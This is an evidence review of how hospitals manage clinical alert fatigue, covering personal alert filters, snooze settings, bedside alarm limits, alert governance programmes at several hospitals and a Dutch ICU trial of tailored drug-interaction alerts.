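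If all 14 doctors had chosen to see only level 1 alerts and had responded as they did in the trial, they would have seen 91% fewer alerts and changed 91% fewer prescriptions. Hiding the same share of alerts at random would have had about the same effect. This calculation leaves out the possibility that doctors pay more attention when they see fewer alerts, and 57 is a small number. Still, some level 1 alerts were wrong. The most common false alert warned of excessive doses of alendronate, an osteoporosis drug, because pharmacists had recorded the length of treatment incorrectly.

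The reasons doctors gave for ignoring alerts support the same conclusion. In the automatic group, 76% of the reasons were that the benefit exceeded the risk, the doctor already knew of the interaction, or the interaction was unimportant. Tamblyn and colleagues note that the software treated a drug a patient had taken for 20 years like a new one, although the danger is greatest when a patient starts or stops a drug. They would limit automatic alerts to new drugs, allergies and illnesses, and leave the rest for an occasional review. The doctors could not have limited their alerts this way with any severity setting.

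### Why a longer snooze did not reduce alerts

Snoozing seems safer than a filter because the alert returns. The University of Iowa's hospital added a snooze button to an alert about blood clots in the veins. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to close the chart of an at-risk patient with no order for preventive drugs such as heparin. The clinician had to order a drug, record that the patient did not need one, or snooze the alert for an hour. This alert made up 13% of all alerts at the hospital. Fewer than 5% of responses changed anything, but 20% of the hospital's orders for clot prevention came through the alert.

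*Seeking the right time for venous thromboembolism prophylaxis alerts* describes an alert that clinicians could snooze for one hour. The designers had expected clinicians to snooze it rarely, during emergencies or when they lacked information, but clinicians snoozed it 67% of the time. The team therefore lengthened the snooze to two hours for five weeks and then to three hours for seven weeks, hoping to cut the number of alerts by a quarter. The number didn't fall. There were 168 alerts per 100 admissions with the one-hour snooze, 179 with two hours and 176 with three. The share of patients who received preventive drugs stayed at about 51%.

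The reason is that only 32% of the alerts were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient, and 55% of those repeats came within four hours of the previous alert. These quick repeats made up about 18% of all alerts, so even a snooze that removed all of them would have missed the target. The alert reached an average of four clinicians per patient, and when one snoozed it, the others still received it.

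The researchers also found that 10 of the 661 clinicians who used the snooze accounted for 17% of snoozes. Five of the ten snoozed more than 90% of their alerts, and four had never ordered a preventive drug through the alert. The researchers concluded that the hospital needed to change its culture and planned to educate these clinicians. That may help with the ten, but the other 83% of snoozes came from other clinicians. If the alert was also reaching clinicians outside the patient's main team, as the researchers suspected, sending it to fewer people would do more than teaching them to answer it. The study measured the use of preventive drugs, not how many patients developed clots, and nobody checked the charts to see whether the snoozes were reasonable.

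### Which alerts would clinicians turn off?

In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found little agreement among clinicians at a university hospital in Rotterdam about which alerts to switch off. If clinicians all chose the same few useless alerts, the hospital could remove them for everyone, and personal settings would be unnecessary.

In October 2005, doctors at one hospital overrode 1,963 drug-interaction alerts. Researchers picked 24 alerts that together accounted for 72% of these overrides. They showed each alert to 24 people, six each from internal medicine, cardiology, surgery and the hospital pharmacy, and asked whether the hospital could safely turn it off everywhere, the only option the software offered. Of the 576 answers, 145 (25%) favoured turning the alert off. No alert had unanimous support for being turned off. The most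 support was for turning off a warning about certain blood-pressure drugs taken with insulin, which 13 of the 24 people favoured.

Pharmacists voted to turn alerts off in 64 of their 144 answers, internists in 42, cardiologists in 34 and surgeons in 5. Much of this difference reflected how each group worked. One warning concerned potassium supplements given with a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium. The Dutch drug database gives this combination its highest grade of seriousness because too much potassium can stop the heart. Internists and cardiologists often wanted to turn off the potassium warnings because they routinely measured potassium in their inpatients. The surgeons admitted that they did not, and wanted to keep the warnings. Cardiologists also deliberately combined some drugs for an effect that would be dangerous in other patients.

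The same warning can be redundant on one ward and necessary on another, which is a reason to tune alerts more narrowly than for the whole hospital. Tuning them by specialty looks more promising than tuning them for each clinician. The six internists agreed that their specialty could do without four alerts, and turning those off would have removed 19% of the alerts they overrode. But people within a specialty also disagreed, and these figures are rough because each group had only six people.

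As in Montreal, the official grade of seriousness was a poor guide to what clinicians wanted, and it did not correlate with their votes. Van der Sijs and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.44) between how often doctors overrode an alert and how many people would turn it off. But no respondent wanted to turn off the warning about combining two drugs that each prolong the QT interval, even though doctors had overridden it 154 times in the month, making it the third most overridden of the 24 alerts. Respondents considered the danger serious and could not easily have worked it out from the types of drug involved. Clinicians may override a warning most of the time and still want to see it, so a hospital that switches off alerts based on override counts alone would remove some that its staff value.

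### Changing alarm limits at the bedside

Individual clinicians have the most control over alerts on bedside monitors, and nurses use that control more than doctors do. The best-known project was at Boston Medical Center, on a ward where portable transmitters continuously monitor heart patients (telemetry). The average number of audible alarms per week fell by 89%, from 87,823 to 9,967, according to *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%* in Becker's Hospital Review.

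Many of the old alarms were "warnings" about a fast or slow heartbeat. They sounded while the reading was out of range and then stopped by themselves. Nurses often waited for that to happen, partly because loose electrodes and movement caused many of them, and the alarm would then sound again. ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, an account by a patient-safety organisation to which the hospital had applied for an award, describes what changed during the six-week trial:

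- The hospital lowered the default limit for a slow heartbeat from 50 to 45 beats per minute and raised the one for a fast heartbeat from 120 to 130.
- Some warnings became silent messages on the screen. Heart-rate warnings became "crisis" alarms, which staff had to look at and act on every time.
- Nurses replaced the patients' electrodes every 24 hours.
- A nurse who found that an alarm was of no clinical importance was expected to adjust the limits to suit the patient. A second nurse had to endorse the change, and a doctor's order followed later.

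The last change let nurses act first, but a doctor still had to sign. HealthExec's *Boston Medical Center innovation reduces alarm fatigue* describes two nurses working together "with a physician's approval", which could mean that the doctor had to agree beforehand. ECRI's account is more specific about the order.

Nobody can tell how much of the 89% fall came from this authority, because the hospital introduced all the changes together. Part of the fall must come from turning sounds into silent messages, which reduces noise but not the number of events the monitor detects. Another part probably comes from ending the repeated alarms that nobody had dealt with. The hospital also trained some nurses to advise their colleagues. Before these changes, it had already standardised the telemetry defaults across its care areas, for which ECRI shortlisted it in 2010.

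*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care unit where staff changed the default alarm settings for the whole unit and held a training session. Targeted alarms fell by 24%, but nurses' attitudes to alarms did not improve. Alarms for certain extra heartbeats rose by 65%, from 3,233 to 5,330, because the project had tightened the limit that triggers them. Defaults can therefore raise or lower the number of alarms whatever individual nurses do.

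*Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* examined 23,624 heart-rate alarms over one month in five units where staff could adjust limits for individual patients but the defaults stayed the same. Staff changed the limits for only 51% of the patients who had these alarms, and the median time to the first change was 17.9 hours. The changes were small, with a median of 5 beats per minute at the upper limit and 1 at the lower. The number of alarms did not fall detectably afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because nurses probably adjust limits for the patients whose monitors sound most. But it suggests that permission alone does little to reduce alarms when nurses are busy, and that Boston's rule that somebody must deal with every alarm may have mattered more than the right to change a limit.

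The evidence on safety is thin. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the Boston hospital attributed no adverse events to the changes, and PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* adds that doctors unanimously thought care was safer. Both are the hospital's judgements of its own project. It compared one ward before and after the changes, without a control ward, and six weeks is too short to detect a rise in events as rare as missed cardiac arrests. Other alarm projects have the same weakness. Veeva's *Effect of altered alarm settings on patient adverse events*, a registry entry for a later pilot trial in intensive care, acknowledges that staff who had changed their defaults earlier noticed no increase in harm, but that the question was "not rigorously studied."

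### Hidden warnings and uneven care

The main objection to personal settings is that the clinicians who need alerts most would turn them off. Van der Sijs and colleagues cite Feldstein and colleagues, who argue for this reason that clinicians should have no control over safety alerts. Committees often share this distrust. A member of one committee told Khan and Schnipper that colleagues insisted on interruptive alerts because they felt that "we don't trust the [end-user] to do the right thing."

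The Rotterdam interviews partly support the objection. Trainees asked to turn off about ten alerts each, compared with about eight for their seniors. One surgical trainee misunderstood a warning and dismissed it as irrelevant. The warning was about the drop in blood pressure that can occur when a patient already taking a diuretic starts a second blood-pressure drug. But the surgeons said their specialty knew too little about drug interactions, and they wanted to keep nearly all the alerts. Clinicians who know they need help will probably keep their alerts, so the danger comes from those who don't know, and a settings menu provides no way to identify them.

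Even a careful clinician sees a rare warning too few times to judge it. If a doctor has seen an alert n times and it was false every time, the true share of correct alerts could still be as high as roughly 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 30 false alerts in a row, as many as one in ten could still be correct. That is far too many to justify switching off a warning about a fatal interaction, yet few doctors would read the thirty-first alert carefully. A hospital that pools the experience of 50 such doctors has 1,500 cases, and if all were false, the upper limit would fall to about 1 in 500. This favours setting hospital-wide rules for rare, serious warnings and letting individual clinicians control the alerts that they see often and whose consequences they can observe.

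Personal settings also make care depend on who is on duty. Suppose a cardiologist switches off the potassium warning after years of measuring potassium every day, then covers a surgical ward for the weekend. The warning stays off, although patients there don't have daily measurements. Settings attached to a patient cause the opposite problem because they stay in place when the staff change. A day nurse may raise a heart-rate limit to 140 for a patient with a fever, and the night nurse, who wasn't told, gets no alarm when bleeding pushes the rate to 138.

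Uniform alerts don't guarantee uniform care. The doctors in the automatic group in Montreal all had the same rules, and they ignored 88% of the alerts they saw. Clinicians already vary in which alerts they read and which they dismiss. A filter makes that variation deliberate and visible to the hospital, which is an advantage if someone reviews the settings. The objection is strongest when a filter covers all of a doctor's patients indefinitely, and weakest when a clinician who has examined a patient sets a filter for that patient alone and it expires soon.

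### Expiry dates, protected alerts and audit

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken setting can do harm, and a snooze has one built in. In Iowa, lengthening the snooze from one hour to three had no visible effect on the use of preventive drugs, so the exact length may matter little for non-urgent alerts. Monitor limits could return to the default when the patient moves to another ward, and the software could prompt each new nurse to confirm them at handover. A doctor's own filter could lapse after some months or when the doctor changes specialty. But each expiry brings back an alert or a question, so short expiry times restore the burden that the settings were meant to relieve.

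Nobody may switch off a protected alert in advance, though a clinician can still override it case by case. In Montreal, doctors could not filter out level 1 as a whole, but they could suppress single alerts within it. A hospital could start its list of protected alerts with those its own staff would refuse to lose. It should not simply copy the vendor's grades, because they poorly matched what clinicians acted on. In Rotterdam, nobody voted to turn off the QT warning or a warning about combining tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection, with medicines that slow its breakdown. That combination can damage the kidneys. Boston's rule that a second nurse must endorse a change is a milder form of protection. It takes little time, but two nurses on the same ward may overlook the same risk.

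Audit is the safeguard with the most practical experience behind it. The Iowa team checked the use of preventive drugs every week and had decided beforehand to return to the one-hour snooze if use fell by a statistically significant amount. From its records, the team could also identify the ten clinicians who used the snooze most, which an average would not have shown. Someone would still have had to read charts or talk to them to learn whether they were neglecting the alert or were the wrong people to receive it.

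Suppressed alerts are harder to audit than overrides. In Rotterdam, the software logged every override for the pharmacists to review, but an alert that never appears leaves no override to log. To make suppressed alerts auditable, the software has to keep running the rule in the background and record what it would have shown. The Montreal researchers did something similar when they counted 4,402 problems that the severity setting had hidden from doctors in the automatic group. With such a record, a hospital can check whether patients were harmed after a warning was hidden, and restore the alert for that clinician or for everyone.

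## How hospitals let clinicians revise or retire shared alerts

Fixing the shared rule behind a faulty alert helps everyone who receives it, but a mistake in the fix could affect every patient, so hospitals pass each change through several people before it goes live. When this takes too long, poor alerts accumulate. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, the informatics team meets monthly to review alerts that clinicians rarely accept, usually 1% of the time or less, but Khan and Schnipper report that the hospital retires at most two alerts a month, out of thousands.

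The team has to take each alert back to the committee that approved it, and committees are reluctant to give up alerts they recommended. Some changes need the agreement of several committees, and the next meeting may be a month away. One staff member described working for months to make the alerts about contrast dye, which patients receive before some scans, match a new policy. Other hospitals have found quicker ways to change alerts, though frontline clinicians there rarely make the final decision.

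### From inventory to release

Tuning starts with an inventory of the alerts in use. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports about 3,125 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, which runs hospitals in several American states. About 1,500 of them were interruptive. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had 419 alerts when it began a tuning programme called Clickbusters in 2020. Staff sorted these into 141 groups by topic and recorded who had built each alert and which clinical expert was responsible for it (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022, *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*).

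The hospital then ranks the alerts by how often they appear and how often clinicians override them. A few alerts usually cause most of the burden, so a small team can make a large difference without reviewing them all. At Mayo, 11 of the 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. In *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology*, Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues (2020) found that 25 of nearly 170 interruptive alerts at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio produced 90% of the interruptions to prescribers.

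Vanderbilt ranked its alerts with a formula that gives extra weight to interruptions:

burden score = total alerts + (10 × interruptive alerts overridden)

Its flu vaccination alerts appeared 39,740 times, and clinicians overrode 6,681 interruptive ones, which gave a score of 106,550. An alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, scored 4,398. An alert with a high score is annoying but not necessarily useless, as the QT warning in Rotterdam showed.

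Each alert also needs a named owner in the clinical service who is responsible for it after its release. The Mayo team recommended this after finding that nobody was sure who held that responsibility. At Brigham and Women's, the person who requested an alert is usually absent when the hospital reviews it, so the reviewers have to guess what problem it was meant to solve. An owner can speed up a change by agreeing to it or delay it by refusing.

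Clinicians then review the alert. At Vanderbilt, the reviewer reads the alert's history, including the reasons for earlier changes, and looks at a random sample of the times it appeared, especially those when a colleague overrode it. The reviewer also writes individually to the people who receive the alert most often, because a personal message gets more useful answers than a survey. After checking the clinical guidelines, the reviewer consults specialists, but weighs their advice against the recipients' views. For example, a cancer specialist may know most about breast screening, but primary-care doctors usually order it and receive the reminders.

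Interviews with staff can often reveal causes that override data don't show. In April 2023, clinicians at Mayo began overriding one alert far more often, until it accounted for almost 10% of all overrides. The alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. The technical team found no error in the rule, but interviews at the site with the most overrides provided several explanations. Mayo had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against Covid-19. It had designed the alert for infection-control staff and only later extended it to nurses and prescribers. Many nurses at that site were new, and they saw this kind of surveillance as outside their job. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting their work.

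Reviewers should first ask whether the alert is needed. If it is, the hospital can correct the rule, exclude certain patients or staff, change when the alert appears, prevent it from repeating for a period, or turn it into a passive notice. McCoy and colleagues advise reviewers to show department leaders the data before asking for a change, and to remind them that leaving an alert alone is not necessarily safe. If the leaders still hesitate, the hospital can try the change briefly or with a few users and reverse it if something goes wrong.

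Healthcare Innovation's *Turning Down the Noise* describes how Hospital Sisters Health System changes the drug alerts it buys from a publisher. A medication alert workgroup decides on changes, a medical informatics committee gives final approval, and an informatics pharmacist enters the changes in the publisher's software. A pharmacy analyst then loads them into a test copy of the record system, where staff check them before they reach clinicians.

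Testing can show whether a revised rule picks out the right patients. Vanderbilt's staff check that the revised alert appears only when it should, and they keep the old version so they can restore it if needed. Silent testing, which Brigham and Women's uses for new alerts, is a stricter check because it uses real patients. Before relying on a revised rule, a hospital could run it silently while the old one stays active and compare the patients each would have flagged, to find the cases the revision misses.

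A silent test can't show whether clinicians understand an alert. *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* (2024) describes how a nurse informaticist, a nurse who specialises in computer systems, tested revised alerts at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta. She and an engineer took a test version of the electronic health record to the wards and asked nurses to spend five to ten minutes thinking aloud while they completed a task that triggered the alert. Most designs needed further changes, even though experts had already reviewed them. The tests also helped persuade people who had requested an alert that it was unlikely to change what nurses did.

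On the day of release, staff confirm that the change has reached the live system. They then watch the number of alerts, read new comments and check the measure that the alert was supposed to improve. Vanderbilt also reviews every alert once or twice a year, but later reviews are easy to neglect. At Brigham and Women's, an informatics staff member said the hospital had "probably slacked a bit" in checking whether alerts still worked after six months.

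### What override comments reveal

Clinicians who override an alert can often type a comment, and hospitals can find broken rules with little effort by reading these comments. At Nationwide, one alert appeared several hundred times for a single patient. The rule stopped the alert only after a nurse had completed a particular record, and no nurse had done so. The doctors who saw the alert could not tell why it kept returning, and they grew frustrated in their comments. In other comments, clinicians described clinical situations that the designers had never considered.

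In early 2019, the hospital added thumbs-up and thumbs-down symbols to its interruptive alerts, which opened a one-question survey. In six months, the hospital received 127 responses about 14 alerts, 89 critical and 38 positive. It learned that emergency doctors were getting an alert intended for ward doctors. The rule checked only the patient's location, so the alert appeared for any emergency doctor who opened the record after the patient had moved to a ward. The team fixed this quickly. It also answered every response, and some clinicians wrote back that they were glad someone had listened.

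Reviewers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center also found an alert about a cardiac rehabilitation programme that no longer existed. One user noticed that many reminders to offer a flu vaccination appeared while the patient was under anaesthesia. Predicting more accurately who needs a vaccination would not have fixed the timing, because these patients might well have needed one.

Comments cover only some of the faults, however. Nationwide's prescribers were seeing about 4,400 interruptive alerts a week before the survey started, so 127 responses in six months is roughly one for every 900 alerts. The people who respond may be unusually annoyed or unusually interested in computers. More importantly, nobody comments on an alert that fails to appear. Some of Nationwide's alerts were meant for all prescribers but left out certain groups, such as fellows, who are doctors training in a specialty.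 The team discovered this by checking the alerts' settings and data.

Reading comments also takes time. Chaparro and colleagues mention that Aaron and colleagues used language-processing software to find "cranky comments", which can point to malfunctioning alerts. A clinical lead at Brigham and Women's told Khan and Schnipper that users could report problems only through the comment box, and that most of the comments were very angry. An angry comment can describe a real fault, but the fault will be fixed only if someone who can change the rule reads the comment.

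### Who decided, and with how much time

Clickbusters, a programme at Vanderbilt, gave frontline clinicians the most hands-on role. About 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff there were already trained to build content in the record system. In 2020, Vanderbilt ran two rounds of about three months each, inviting these staff and others who were interested to choose, review and improve alerts. The 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts, changed 42 and switched off ten. They earned points for each stage, with more for burdensome or complicated alerts, and the winners received gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy. McCoy and colleagues do not mention releasing participants from other duties. Some participants spent two hours on the work and others 20 or more, while the organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme.

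Participants could design and often build a change, but they still needed approval through the hospital's existing system. Reviewers usually approved the changes quickly because each came with a standard analysis. The suggestion that removed the most alerts came from a primary-care doctor who had not trained as a builder, so Vanderbilt's staff made the change for the doctor. They switched off a single alert about chronic illness care, which accounted for 40,813 of the 71,227 weekly alerts that the programme removed.

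At Nationwide, a team of one doctor with informatics training and two analysts decided on every request for a new interruptive alert and every change to an existing one. Anyone who wanted a new alert had to describe the current workflow, supply data showing the need, and explain how they would monitor the effect. The team could choose a less disruptive format instead. A wider group, including a trainee doctor and a nurse practitioner, had helped to identify the causes of excess alerts, and frontline clinicians contributed comments. Interruptive alerts to prescribers fell from 7,250 a week to 4,400 by October 2018, and further in spring 2019.

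In Atlanta, the nurse informaticist led the project with support from a doctor and an engineer. She chose four of the ten most frequent nursing alerts, which together caused 43% of interruptions to nurses. Many of the original alerts were long because committees had wanted to include everything relevant. Her team shortened the text, moved alerts to a better moment in nurses' work, and let nurses complete the task from within the alert. The project's main changes took an estimated 74 hours over three months: 50 for her own work, 10 for collecting data, 9 for meetings with the alerts' owners, and 5 for committee meetings. The owners approved the final designs, although *A Discount Approach* calls her "empowered".

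At Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist, a teaching hospital in North Carolina, trainee doctors in internal medicine surveyed their peers to find the most bothersome alerts. *Resident-Driven Clinical Decision Support Governance* (2024) reports that 29 of 115 trainees replied. Sepsis alerts ranked first, followed by reminders to order a cholesterol test after a heart attack and reminders to renew heart monitoring. The trainees examined the rules behind these alerts and proposed changes to a committee of about ten informatics doctors, nurses and analysts, which helped shape the changes and approved them.

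The old cholesterol rule was too broad. The alert appeared if the patient had not had a cholesterol test in the past day and had either a heart attack on the problem list or a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Troponin can rise for many reasons other than a heart attack. The new rule required chest pain alongside the raised troponin and accepted a cholesterol test from the past month. The hospital also limited the monitoring reminders to daytime hours, when the patient's main team was on duty, and showed the emergency department's sepsis alerts only to emergency clinicians.

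University of Utah Health set up a committee in 2015 to vet new alerts and review existing ones. *A Pragmatic Guide to Establishing Clinical Decision Support Governance* (2018) reports an unusual requirement that the intended recipients want a proposed alert. This gives frontline clinicians something close to a veto, but only over new alerts. *Fighting Alert Fatigue to Improve Patient Safety and Standardization of Care* describes a less strict check at Cleveland Clinic, where a committee asks people who request an alert what problem they want to solve. Utah also moved some alerts to other parts of the record, asked users about problems, and occasionally ran experiments to test whether an alert worked. In three years, its burden of alerts and reminders fell by 53.8%, even though the hospital kept adding new ones.

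| Hospital | Who proposed changes | Who approved them | Staff time | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | 24 volunteers, mostly trained builders | Existing governance groups | 2 to over 20 hours each, plus about 120 to prepare | 71,227 fewer alerts a week, from 488,425 |
| Nationwide | Improvement group and users' comments | Three-person alert team | Standing team | 7,250 to 4,400 interruptive alerts a week |
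| Atlanta | Nurse informaticist | Alert owners, after committee review | About 74 hours | 88,710 to 51,474 interruptive nursing alerts a month |
| Wake Forest | Trainee doctors | Governance committee | Not reported | Cholesterol reminders 889 to 27 a week; monitoring reminders 910 to 496 |
| Utah | Committee and users | Committee; recipients had to want new alerts | Existing resources | 53.8% lower burden over three years |
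| Mayo | Informatics team and expert panel | Governance subcommittee | Team met every two weeks | No count after the changes |

Frontline clinicians did not have full authority to tune existing alerts in any of these programmes. They came closest at Vanderbilt, where they could build the new version themselves, and in Atlanta, where a nurse led the work. At Wake Forest they made recommendations, and at Nationwide they supplied information while specialists decided.

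Nationwide achieved a large fall in alerts with a central team, so letting frontline clinicians decide doesn't seem necessary. The size of the reductions can't be compared across programmes, because Vanderbilt counted passive notices as well as interruptions, and Atlanta counted only interruptions to nurses. The programmes more plausibly succeeded because somebody had the time and data to find the worst alerts and could get a decision quickly. At Brigham and Women's, by contrast, the staff who found poor alerts had little time for the work and depended on committees that wanted to keep those alerts.

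### Michigan switches off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's governing committee for clinical AI shut down an entire sepsis alerting tool. The tool used a model from Epic Systems, which also supplies the record software at most of the hospitals discussed here. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model had begun to produce spurious alerts. Researchers also questioned its accuracy on other grounds. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, described the shutdown in a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

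Bedside staff could dismiss individual sepsis alerts, but the committee decided to turn them all off. The relationship between fever and sepsis that the model had learned no longer held, and raising the threshold would have reduced the number of alerts without fixing that. The case for a shutdown was therefore stronger than for an alert that is merely too sensitive.

Michigan made this decision quickly, while some changes at Brigham and Women's take months. Michigan had a committee with clear responsibility for the model, and the pandemic made the problem hard to ignore. If accuracy had declined more slowly, the decision might have taken longer. A hospital that wants to act this fast should settle in advance who can suspend a model, including at night and on weekends, and what staff will use instead.

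### How much did the programmes achieve?

All the programmes with results compared alerts before and after the changes, and none had a control hospital. Other factors, such as patient numbers, the season or an update to the record software, could have altered the number of alerts. Hospitals also choose the alerts causing the most trouble at the time. An alert at an unusual peak will probably appear less often later even if nobody changes it, an effect called regression to the mean. This matters for alerts like Mayo's isolation alert, which became suddenly more frequent in April 2023.

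Some of the falls are too large or too direct for these explanations. An alert that staff switch off stops in any season. Nationwide's alerts had been rising for 16 months before its project, so a temporary peak is unlikely to explain the later fall. Chaparro and colleagues also found that alerts per 1,000 hours that prescribers spent logged in fell by more than 35%, so a quieter hospital is an unlikely explanation too. In Atlanta, the first comparison was between the first and second halves of 2022, so the season could have contributed. But nurses saw 58% fewer interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023 than in the same months of 2022 (222,959 compared with 532,265).

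The Wake Forest result compares one week of data before the changes with one week after. The drop in cholesterol reminders from 889 to 27 is too large to dismiss, but ordinary variation in the number of monitored patients could explain part of the smaller fall in monitoring reminders. The paper gives that fall as 55%, but its own counts show 45%. Internal medicine doctors stopped receiving the emergency department's sepsis alerts because the hospital excluded them as recipients, while emergency clinicians still got the alerts.

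Vanderbilt made the most serious attempt to account for outside changes, which mattered because its first round began in March 2020, as the pandemic disrupted normal care. McCoy and colleagues measured how much the number of unmodified alerts had fallen and discounted the fall in modified alerts by the same percentage. For example, if unmodified alerts fell by 20%, they counted only 80% of the fall in modified alerts.

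This adjustment works for an alert that staff switched off, but not for one they changed. Suppose an alert appeared 100 times a week before a change and 80 times afterwards, while unmodified alerts also fell by 20%. The change had no effect, but under this method 80% of the drop of 20 alerts, or 16, would be attributed to it. A better calculation would estimate how many alerts to expect without the change, here 80, and subtract the number that appeared, which gives zero. The method therefore overstates the benefit of modifications whenever alerts are falling for other reasons.

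Clickbusters reports a 15.43% reduction in alerts, but this figure is the sum of two percentages with different baselines. The reduction was 14.6% of the original 488,425 weekly alerts, and would have been about 6% without the one alert about chronic illness. The paper calls the removed alerts "clicks", but only 42,982 of the original weekly alerts were interruptive, and a passive notice may not need a click. The chronic illness alert appeared almost as often as all the interruptive alerts combined, so much of the reduction probably came from passive notices.

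Atlanta's time savings are also an estimate. The team multiplied the number of alerts by eight seconds instead of timing the nurses, so the fall from 197 hours a month to 114 reflects only the fall in alerts. At five seconds per alert, close to the figure Khan and Schnipper cite for another health system, the saving would be about 52 hours a month instead of 83. Either estimate compares well with the 74 hours of work, provided the alerts do not return. But the saved time is spread across all the hospital's nurses, a few seconds at a time, so it is not equivalent to having another nurse on the ward.

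The nurses' responses are more informative than the hours. They acted on 7.9% of alerts before the changes and 16.0% afterwards. Removing alerts that nurses ignored would raise this percentage by itself, but the number of alerts they acted on also rose, from about 42,000 in six months to about 49,000, while the total fell by more than 220,000. The better wording and timing may have helped nurses to respond. Easier buttons may also have increased the count without changing patients' care, since it includes any action taken through the alert.

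Nationwide checked whether staff still did two tasks after it changed the related alerts. When it switched off a reminder to review patients' tobacco history, staff recorded that history as often as before. The share of admission orders signed within 24 hours fell slightly after the hospital changed an alert about signing them. Both results describe what staff did, and the hospital did not test whether the changes helped or harmed patients.

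The published programmes also give a selective picture. In most cases, the people who ran the project also evaluated it, and a hospital whose committee changed nothing has little reason to publish. One of the Atlanta authors co-founded and holds shares in a company that sells software for analysing alerts. Khan and Schnipper's interviews help balance this picture because they describe a hospital's routine work instead of a special project, but it is uncertain how common the slow progress they describe is elsewhere.

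Some programmes have stronger evidence than others that their reductions last. Utah reported its figure after three years, and both Nationwide and Atlanta recorded further falls after their first results. McCoy and colleagues give results only for the period after each round. A single clean-up is not enough, because an alert that works today can fail after a change in practice, as Mayo's did when universal masking ended. Khan and Schnipper cite a study that estimated that a drug alert costs $252 to $518 to create and a further 10% to 20% of that each year to maintain. Maintaining 1,000 such alerts would cost about $25,000 to $104,000 a year.

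## What happens to patients when low-value alerts are removed

When an alert is removed, clinicians may pay more attention to the alerts that remain, or they may miss a problem that the removed alert would have caught. The programmes in the previous section mostly counted alerts, so they can't show how large either effect was. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) came closer in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units (ICUs). They tested whether doctors would give fewer dangerous drug combinations if the software warned them only about interactions that matter in intensive care.

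### Which alerts the Dutch experts kept

Most Dutch hospitals take their interaction warnings from the G-standard, a national database that pharmacists maintain and that originated in outpatient care. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) explain in the trial's protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, that ICU patients are more vulnerable to interactions than other patients because they take many drugs and their kidneys and liver often work poorly. But staff also monitor them continuously, so doctors can accept some combinations that would be too risky elsewhere.

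The researchers asked a national panel of hospital pharmacists and intensive care doctors to judge which interactions mattered. They picked candidates from the G-standard by severity and by how often they occurred in ICUs. An interaction counted as relevant if doctors should always avoid it, or if it called for more monitoring than ICU patients normally get. In each of two rounds, panel members answered a questionnaire and then met to discuss it. The panel assessed 148 interactions, agreed on 139, and judged 53 of those (38%) irrelevant in intensive care (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2020, *Improving medication safety in the Intensive Care by identifying relevant drug-drug interactions*).

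The staff van der Sijs and colleagues interviewed in Rotterdam agreed much less than the Dutch panel about which alerts to drop. The panel had an easier task because it considered only one kind of ward and its members could talk through their disagreements.

Its list still covered a common problem. *Clinically relevant potential drug-drug interactions in intensive care patients* (Bakker, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 103,871 ICU patients. Only about half of the potential interactions detected were clinically relevant, but 38% of patients had at least one relevant interaction. The most frequent of these involved drugs that prolong the QT interval, the heart drug digoxin, or anti-inflammatory painkillers.

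### How the trial ran

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually receives the intervention, starting at a randomly assigned time. Bakker's team invited the 12 Dutch ICUs that used the same patient record software. Nine joined, and the other three were about to change systems. An independent researcher randomised the order in which the units would switch to the new alerts, with one switch planned each month. Patients admitted before their unit switched formed the control group. The team rejected an ordinary trial with a no-alert group because they considered it unethical to withhold alerts from doctors who already relied on them.

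The units received training and feedback along with the new list of alerts. A researcher trained the doctors on site, and before the switch each unit got two reports comparing its drug interactions with those of the other units. During its first month with the new alerts, a unit could also ask to add or drop one. Training and feedback alone may have made doctors more careful, so the trial tests the combined effect of all these changes.

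The results cover 9,887 patients admitted between September 2018 and September 2019. Patients in the control group received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 26.2 in the intervention group. The intervention group's rate was 26% lower, but some of that gap came from differences between units and between their patients. After adjusting for these, Bakker and colleagues estimated a reduction of 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), or about four combinations per 1,000 administrations.

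The team designed the trial to detect a 20% fall, which a senior intensive care doctor on the team considered clinically relevant, and the confidence interval excludes an effect that large. Still, few trials of alert tuning have been randomised, and a fall of 5% or more in dangerous combinations is worth having if doctors are also interrupted less often.

Bakker (2023) reports in the doctoral thesis *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* that doctors also monitored patients more closely when they did give a high-risk combination. Under the protocol, a combination counted as properly handled if the records showed a suitable precaution, such as a blood test, an ECG or a change of dose. In intensive care, these precautions may matter as much as avoiding the combination, because a patient may need both drugs.

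Bakker also reports shorter ICU stays, as do Bellmann and Weiler (2024) in *Arzneimittelinteraktionen bei kritisch Kranken*, a German-language review of drug interactions in critically ill patients. Length of stay is the outcome closest to a benefit for patients, but shorter stays are hard to attribute to the alerts. In a stepped-wedge trial, the intervention periods come later on average than the control periods, so anything else that shortened stays during the year could look like an effect of the alerts. The protocol called for adjusting for time trends only if necessary, and described the risk as limited because the trial was short.

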